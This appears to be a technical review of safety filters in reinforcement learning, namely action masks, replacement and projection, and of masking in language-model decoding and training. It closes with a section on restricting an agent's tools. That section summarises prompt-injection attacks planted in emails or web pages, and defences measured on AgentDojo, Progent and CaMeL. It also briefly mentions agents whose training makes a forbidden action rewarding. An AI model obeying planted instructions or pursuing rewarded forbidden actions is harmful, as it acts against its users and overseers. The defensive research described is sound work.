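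Random substitutes can also make a weak policy look better than it is. In the obstacle task, agents with replacement often reached the goal during training, when they sampled their actions, but none reached it in ten example runs in which they always proposed their most probable action.

The walking task also gives a rough estimate of how much the prohibition lowers the score. An agent trained without any power limit scored 2,178, about 12 per cent more than the agent with the ray mask, although scores varied by about 1,000 from run to run. Only 0.05 per cent of the unrestricted agent's actions would have met the limit.

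All the masks increased computing time. Training on the obstacle task took about 3 minutes without a mask and 40 minutes or more with one, mostly because the program had to compute a new safe set at every step. In the walking task, where the safe set never changed, training took 21 minutes without a mask, 33 minutes with the generator mask and an estimated 60 hours with the distributional mask.

### Projection and the lost gradient

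Projection changes a proposal as little as possible, but it can keep the learner from reaching the best action. Suppose an action is a pair of numbers (x, y), it is safe if x is at most 1, and the best action is (0.5, 0.8). The policy proposes (1.5, 0.2), and the filter executes the nearest safe action, (1, 0.2). The filter would execute the same action if x were 1.4 or 1.6, so the policy learns to change only y. It gets stuck proposing (1.5, 0.8), which the filter turns into (1, 0.8).

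This is the action aliasing described earlier, and Markgraf and colleagues prove that it affects all proposals on a line perpendicular to the edge of the safe set. The problem is worse at a corner. If y also may not exceed 1, a proposal of (1.5, 1.5) becomes (1, 1), and small changes to either number don't change the result.

If the projection is the last layer of the policy, the program calculates how the executed action changes with the proposed one. In the first example this gives the matrix

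| | Change in proposed x | Change in proposed y |
|---|---|---|
| Change in executed x | 0 | 0 |
| Change in executed y | 0 | 1 |

and multiplying by it always deletes the x part of the gradient. If the projection belongs to the environment, a perfect value network would delete the same part of the gradient. A real network makes errors, and its estimates may slope slightly where the true values are flat, which sometimes lets the policy find its way back.

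Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable values are the same in both designs. For certain algorithms with stochastic policies, the individual updates are also identical, because these algorithms learn only the value of each state and use the log-probability of the proposed action. Neither depends on where the projection is applied. The two designs therefore differ mainly for methods like TD3.

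The first of three remedies applies when the projection is part of the environment. It subtracts a penalty from the reward, proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. The second adds this distance directly to the policy's training loss. This pulls proposals back only to the edge of the safe set and doesn't account for later corrections. The third, introduced by Markgraf and colleagues, trains a second value network to predict the total of all future penalties. This can push proposals further inside the safe set when that avoids later corrections.

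The experiments tested these remedies on four tasks: a pendulum, a two-dimensional drone, navigation around obstacles, and a building with a battery and a heat pump. Each setting had seven training runs. The table gives average returns with TD3, using the best of four penalty weights for each remedy.

| Task | In the environment | In the environment, with penalty | In the policy | In the policy, with distance in the loss | In the policy, with second value network |
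|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, projection inside the policy did much worse on three of the four tasks, and several training runs never converged. Both remedies for that design helped on every task, though their results are somewhat inflated because the best of four weights was picked after the fact. Returns also varied widely between runs. Adding the distance to the loss did best in navigation, where an obstacle always blocks the direct route and the best safe action usually lies on the edge of the safe set. The second value network did better where the best action was often inside the set.

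The penalty in the environment had mixed results, so the advice to penalise every correction needs qualifying. In the building, a penalty weight of 1 reduced corrections from about 17 per day to zero, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. The agent had learned to avoid the filter and did its task less well as a result. With A2C, a simpler on-policy method, the penalty raised the pendulum's return from −177 to −25 at one weight but only to −156 at another. In navigation, every weight made A2C perform worse.

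Projection also has practical drawbacks. Placing it inside the policy made training 3 to 12 times slower. Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors could leave the program unable to find any safe action. They also noticed that an action on the edge of the safe set often leads to a state with few safe actions, so several unsafe proposals in a row can leave the agent with hardly any safe actions to choose from.

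### Masks with different risk thresholds

The filters described so far are designed to prevent every failure that is possible under the model. Pranger and Könighofer also tested masks that permit a small risk, using grid worlds built with the MiniGrid library. In the first grid world, the agent crosses slippery ground next to lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. On a slippery cell, it has a 10 per cent chance of sliding in the direction of the slope.

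The experiments used thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 for the risk of each action, which in effect set how far the agent must stay from the lava. If each step carries a 10 per cent chance of sliding one cell closer, an agent two cells away has about a 1 per cent chance of sliding twice in a row and falling in. From three cells away, it would have to slide three times in a row, which has a probability of about 0.1 per cent. Lowering the threshold tenfold therefore keeps the agent roughly one cell further from the lava.

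With either threshold, the agents still fell in occasionally, as expected when the limit applies to each action and not to the whole run.

In the second world, an opponent patrols the grid and the agent loses 1 if caught. The threshold was zero, and the shield was built on the assumption that the opponent would always make the worst possible move for the agent. The masked agent quickly learned to reach the goal while avoiding capture. The agent without a mask never learned to evade the opponent, and its reward stayed low throughout training. The mask handled evasion, which was the hard part of the task, so the masked agent only had to find a route.

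In both worlds, the software generated the shield's model from the environment, so the model matched the environment exactly. The tests therefore do not show how a mask performs when its model is wrong.

### Why experiments disagree about the cost of filtering

Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter does not lower the return of the best safe policy an agent can eventually learn. They also tested filtered agents in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. These agents had no violations during training and ended with rewards at least as high as those of unfiltered agents. The filters were only approximations, so the theorem did not guarantee the absence of violations.

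The other experiments include both clear gains and clear losses from filtering, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in design, such as how many safe actions the filter permits. The continuous mask in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues had to fit a centred box inside the safe set, and with PPO it did worse than replacement. When Stolz and colleagues allowed slanted shapes, masks matched replacement on a similar drone, where a box often could not satisfy the safety conditions at all. The earlier mask's poor result with PPO may therefore be due more to the shape of the permitted set than to masking itself.

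The information the learner receives also affects the results. Discrete PPO with replacement scored −0.13 or −0.42, depending only on which action received the credit. TD3 with projection did well or failed to converge, depending on where the designer placed the projection. Within each comparison, the filter and the task were the same, so the filter's restrictions cannot explain the difference.

Training time affects the comparison too, because Oh and colleagues' theorem describes what happens after unlimited training. The three-dimensional drone trained for only 50,000 steps, while the walking robot trained for 3 million. An unfiltered agent that performs badly after a short run may just be learning slowly. On the two-dimensional drone, three of ten unfiltered runs had not converged after 200,000 steps, but the average reward during training ended close to that of the distributional mask.

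Some comparisons also put the unfiltered agent at a disadvantage. In the walking task, its episode ended whenever it exceeded the power limit, so often that it could hardly practise walking. Once Stolz and colleagues removed the limit, the same algorithm learned to walk well. The final tests may also be unfair to unfiltered agents. On the two-dimensional drone, they scored −0.80 after training, much worse than the −0.23 with the distributional mask, although the two had ended training at similar rewards. Comparisons between filters are more reliable, because all filtered agents faced the same restrictions.

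These experiments suggest that filtering usually speeds up learning when the permitted set is large and the update matches the filter. They do not support a general ranking of masks, replacement and projection. Krasowski and colleagues cite a cruise control study by Brosowsky and colleagues in which the agent learned slightly faster with a mask than with projection. They also cite a driving study by Wang in which the car reached the goal less often with a mask than with projection, possibly because the mask gave it only three actions.

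### From simulation to real machines

Most of these tasks are small, and all the experiments with full results above took place in simulation. The designers also knew the equations of motion and the largest possible disturbance. Even the three-dimensional drone, with 12 state variables, used simplified equations. When a shield has to estimate unknown dynamics during training, as in the gravity environment described earlier, the agent may give up much more reward.

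Krasowski and colleagues argue that their results probably carry over to real systems, because engineers often describe a complicated machine with a simple model plus a disturbance term. This approach works if the disturbance term covers everything the model leaves out. Engineers can check the model against recorded behaviour, but the recordings may not include the rare events that cause accidents.

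Only a handful of the 47 studies of provably safe methods surveyed by Krasowski and colleagues included physical experiments. Pham and colleagues, for example, used projection to keep a robot arm from colliding with obstacles, and Kochdumper and colleagues used it on a small racing car. Markgraf and colleagues also cite experiments with real quadrotors by Bejarano and colleagues (2025). In those experiments, as in earlier simulations, agents trained with a penalty proportional to each correction often did better than agents trained with a constant penalty or none.

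## Observations of large trained systems: game agents and language models

Large systems trained with a mask rarely have an unmasked version for comparison, because training a second system could cost as much as training the first. The evidence on language models is somewhat better, because researchers have repeated some of the training on smaller models with and without a correctly applied mask.

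### Masks in game agents

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 in 2019, had 1,837,080 possible actions, each combining one of 30 kinds of action, 4 delays, 189 targets and 81 positions around a target. Berner, Brockman and colleagues report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that between 8,000 and 80,000 of these are valid on an average step, depending on the character. An agent choosing at random from the full list would therefore pick a valid action between 0.4 and 4 per cent of the time.

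AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for StarCraft II, chooses a type of action, then the units to carry it out, then a target. Masks remove the options that earlier choices have ruled out. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players. But both AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had other aids besides masks. AlphaStar learned from human games before it started reinforcement learning, and OpenAI Five left some decisions, such as buying items, to hand-written scripts.

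### Zero probabilities in language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, so its actions are tokens and its state is the text so far. The number of possible actions is large, about 50,000 for GPT-2, for example.

Most programs that sample from language models set the probability of many tokens to zero. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines the common rules. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. If five tokens have probabilities of 50, 30, 12, 5 and 3 per cent, top-p with p = 0.9 keeps the first three, which add up to 92 per cent, and renormalisation raises them to about 54, 33 and 13 per cent. A third rule, min-p, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the highest one.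 With a fraction of one tenth, it keeps the first four tokens.

*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) made the link to game agents explicit. Its algorithm, NLPO, uses top-p as an invalid-action mask during training. It takes the permitted tokens from a copy of the policy that it updates only periodically.

Truncation removes improbable tokens, whether or not they are harmful. If the most probable token in the example began a harmful answer, top-p would raise that token's probability. The set of removed tokens also changes as the weights change, unlike the fixed masks in Huang and Ontañón's proof.

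### What a grammar does to the output

Grammar-constrained decoding is closer to a mask on illegal moves. As the model writes, a parser removes every next token that would make grammatical text impossible. Programmers use this to make a model produce valid code or database queries.

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed how much this can change what a model writes. They asked Mixtral for a string of binary digits ending in 1, and without a grammar its output met the request about 90 per cent of the time. They then imposed the grammar from the earlier example, which accepts 00000 and any five-digit string beginning with 1. Only 30 per cent of the strings then ended in 1, because the mask turned every string that began with 0 into 00000.

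Their correction, ASAp, estimates the chance that the model would finish a given opening grammatically. Every estimate starts at 1. After each sample, ASAp lowers the estimates to account for the probability that the mask removed along the way. Once it has produced 00000, its estimate for a first digit of 0 is close to zero, so it rarely starts that way again. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values and never fall below them.

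In tests on 36 problems with Mistral-7B, using 2,000 samples for each, ASAp roughly halved the squared error in the output distribution on two kinds of programming problem (from 2.26 to 1.24 and from 1.85 to 0.80), but slightly increased it on six parsing problems. The effect on correctness varied far more. The number of correct programs rose from 12 to 1,588 on one problem and fell from 363 to 69 on another. On the latter, ASAp was still far from its target distribution after 2,000 samples, while the plain mask happened to favour the model's most likely output.

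Later methods are faster. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) draws corrected samples with a Markov chain, which repeatedly revises one sample. *The Parser Already Knows* trains a small model once for each grammar, on 1,000 unconstrained texts. The small model uses the parser's state and the next token to estimate the probability that the finished text will be grammatical, and each permitted token's probability is multiplied by that estimate. This made the KL divergence from the target four to five times lower than under a plain mask, and text generation took at most 1.25 times as long. ASAp took up to 20 times as long as the mask and, on average, ended further from the target than the mask did, so its convergence proof is little help to someone who needs only a few samples.

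Another solution is to train the model under the grammar, so that it learns which beginnings lead to good endings. On a task called Gloss, *GrammarRL* (2026) reports a score of at least 0.554 for a model with a billion parameters trained this way. Without that training, always taking the most probable permitted token scored 0.339, and tracking ten candidate texts at once scored 0.236. Rather than restoring the original model's distribution, GrammarRL replaces it with one that earns more reward under the mask, much as masked training does for a game agent.

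### Truncated sampling during training

Truncated sampling helps training by keeping extremely improbable tokens from becoming targets for the update. However, it destabilises training if the learner computes the update from the full list of tokens, so DeepSeek reuses the sampler's mask in the learner. Reusing the mask in combination with top-p sampling also kept the model from mixing languages.

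Microsoft AI (2026) adopted the same remedy for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, whose base model has a trillion parameters. When the gradient included the excluded tokens, training could diverge within a few steps. Reusing the mask substantially reduced the divergence between the sampling and learning policies, but required storing and replaying it. Both companies describe the mask in a single paragraph without figures, so their accounts show that the fix is used at scale but not how much it helps.

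In the ten-step experiment described earlier, Wang and colleagues also tested their nine-billion-parameter model on four public sets of mathematics problems. The table shows its accuracy after training, averaged over four random seeds.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated sampling, learner without the mask | 85.0% | 36.9% | 32.1% | 71.7% |
| Truncated sampling, learner with the mask | 91.5% | 50.0% | 39.4% | 84.7% |
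| No truncation | 92.2% | 49.6% | 40.2% | 84.4% |

Truncation did almost no harm when the learner also applied the mask. The damage came from the mismatch between sampler and learner, even though the sampler removed only about 1 per cent of the probability on average in the smaller model.

The direction of the drift depended on how the program assigns advantages to tokens. It scores each response against the average of its group, so the advantages within a group add up to zero. But it applies a response's advantage to every token in that response, and long responses fail more often, so the average advantage per token is negative. The drift therefore raises the logits of excluded tokens, as in the four-action example with a reward of −1. As these tokens gain probability, the sampler discards more probability, and the drift becomes stronger.

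In a two-billion-parameter model, this feedback reduced accuracy from 45.8 per cent to 28.1 per cent after 25 steps and to zero after 50. When the learner applied the mask, accuracy was 69.2 per cent after 100 steps. Adjusting the advantages so that they averaged zero over tokens delayed the collapse by only 17 or 18 steps, and token-level importance weights removed only 2 per cent of the drift. When the program excluded over-length responses from the update, the average advantage became positive and the model's choices became steadily less random instead.

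A safety mask can hide such drift, so a designer should also monitor the probabilities that the network would give without the mask.

The mistake is uncommon among developers who disclose their methods. Wang and colleagues found that, of 55 technical reports, recipes and software packages that specified the sampling method used in training, seven truncated or otherwise altered the sampling without correcting for it. Several software packages added a correction only in 2026.

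Another reason to save the mask instead of recomputing it is that the program that generates text and the program that trains the model round numbers differently. When Wang and colleagues recomputed the list of permitted tokens in the learner, the sampled token was missing from it about 0.06 per cent of the time, or about five tokens in a response of 8,000.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, use a mask to reduce the effect of these rounding differences. If rounding changes each logit by at most ε, a token's log-probability changes by at most about 2ε(1 − p), where p is its probability. This limit is 0.02ε for a token with a probability of 99 per cent and nearly 2ε for a very rare token. The mask therefore removes the rarest tokens from both sampling and learning, keeping those with at least about two millionths of the top token's probability. The paper calls the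 remaining tokens "safe", meaning numerically stable.

*Stale but Stable*, which avoids the mismatch by not truncating, reports a divergence between sampler and learner of only about 0.001.

### When training itself removes options

Reinforcement learning can have an effect like that of a mask even when nobody applies one. A softmax gives every possible text some probability, but if a program samples eight answers each time it attempts a problem, a one-in-a-million solution will appear about once in 125,000 attempts. The program can't directly reward a solution it never samples.

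Researchers disagree about how much this limits language models. They usually measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers to a problem is correct. *SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) summarises 2025 analyses by Yue and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning mostly reinforces solutions the starting model already produces. Training reliably raises pass@1 but often does not raise pass@k as much when k is large. On this view, training makes the model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt but does not enable it to solve many new problems.

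Wu and colleagues also proved a theorem about a model's "empirical support", the set of correct solutions whose probability is above some small threshold. If the threshold is so low that training is unlikely to sample anything below it, standard reinforcement learning with a KL penalty adds no solutions to this set. The result assumes that training raises the probability of only the solutions it samples. In a real network, learning on one problem can also raise the probability of an unsampled solution to another, because both use the same weights.

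Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL*, after much longer training on a wider range of tasks. Their trained models did better than the starting model at many values of k, and solved some problems on which the starting model failed at every attempt. But such failures can't prove that the starting model was unable to find a solution. Even after 256 failures in a row, the true chance of success per attempt could be as high as 1.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, which is high enough for a solution to turn up often during training.

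Lee and colleagues keep the KL penalty but change its reference, multiplying the reference probabilities by a factor that favours places where the model is uncertain how to continue. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, under three training algorithms. The factor can make a rare solution common enough to sample, but it leaves actions masked in the reference model at probability zero.

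*Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how a language model loses valid options during training. Rewarding a sampled token lowers the probability of every other token, including valid alternatives. Punishing an error doesn't reverse this, because the update raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their current probabilities, so tokens that have become unlikely gain little.

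Suppose the error has a probability of 20 per cent, the most likely token 79 per cent and a valid alternative 1 per cent. Penalising the error raises the most likely token's logit 79 times as much as the alternative's. The alternative's probability therefore falls, even though its logit rises slightly. Once the alternative is rare enough, training stops sampling it and cannot directly raise its probability again.

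To estimate what a model loses by concentrating on its most probable tokens, the paper gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B the beginnings of correct solutions to 1,000 problems and checks how highly the model ranks the next token of each solution.

| Tokens kept | Share of the solutions' next tokens included |
|---|---|
| 1 | 83.84% |
| 4 | 95.52% |
| 8 | 97.47% |
| 16 | 98.46% |

The paper treats the missing 16 per cent in the first row as lost valid reasoning. That is probably too pessimistic, since a different word can continue a correct solution equally well. But small losses per token add up. If they were independent, a mask that kept only the top eight tokens would leave just 8 per cent of 100-token solutions reachable word for word.

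After an error, the proposed remedy adds a term to the update that raises the total probability of the reference model's top eight tokens, excluding the error itself. It does not use these tokens as a mask. Compared with training under a KL penalty, the remedy raised pass@1 by up to 6 per cent, and it recovered 1.5 to 3.3 per cent in pass@k that standard training tends to lose. The paper calls the eight tokens a "safe manifold", but here too "safe" does not refer to harm.

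Shrinking a model's support does not make it safe, because reward determines which options disappear. A harmful option that earns reward is likely to become more common once training has sampled it.

### Forbidden words and forbidden meanings

A grammar mask works because a parser can decide whether a partial text can still be completed grammatically. No comparable test exists for most harmful meanings. Suppose a publisher wants a model to discuss a detective novel without revealing the murderer, and masks the murderer's name. The model can still identify him as "the victim's brother". The mask also blocks harmless sentences that use the name, such as a description of that character in the first chapter.

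As *The Parser Already Knows* points out, a single token may also be only part of a word, so a mask on a word has to follow the text across several tokens.

Almost any unfinished sentence can still end harmlessly, so a mask built from the safe action set would permit nearly every token until the last few. Recognising which of those to block would require a reliable way to judge meaning. Masking individual tokens therefore suits rules about form, such as code syntax, better than rules about meaning.

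### Removing tools from an agent

Language models increasingly act through tools, such as programs that send email, edit files or make payments. A designer can remove a tool from the agent's list or have a separate program reject certain calls. If the payment tool is unavailable, the agent cannot make a payment through it, whatever text it generates. Because the restriction applies to actions, nobody has to judge the meaning of the text.

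Removing a tool works like a mask, while rejecting a call after the model proposes it is closer to action replacement, usually with an error message. Either way, the rule has to be enforced outside the model, because an instruction not to use a tool only lowers the probability of a call.

Most published tests measure protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a filter that selects the tools needed for a task before the agent reads any outside data. The filter reduced the share of successful attacks from about half to 7.5 per cent. It can't help when the tools needed for the task could also carry out the attack, as in 17 per cent of the test cases. It also fails when the agent can't choose its tools in advance because its next step depends on an earlier result.

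Finer rules can depend on the details of a call, for instance by permitting payments only to listed recipients. In this they resemble a state-dependent mask. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, wrote such rules for the AgentDojo tasks. The attack success rate fell from 41.2 to 2.2 per cent, and the agents remained about as useful as before.

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) measured how much usefulness an agent loses under a stricter system, CaMeL. One model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and a second reads outside data but cannot call tools. A separate program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against a security policy. The agent completed 77 per cent of the AgentDojo tasks with provable security, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without the system.

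The guarantee does not protect against harm that the policy, as written, allows. The tests also involve outsiders trying to misdirect an agent, so they provide little evidence about an agent whose own training has made a forbidden action rewarding, although a rule enforced outside the model would block the same call in both cases.

The protection also depends on how much each remaining tool can do. A designer can check every possible effect of a tool that only reads a calendar, because there are few. A tool that runs any command on a computer has so many possible effects that permitting or forbidding the whole tool is a crude choice. Judging each command separately raises some of the same difficulties as judging text.
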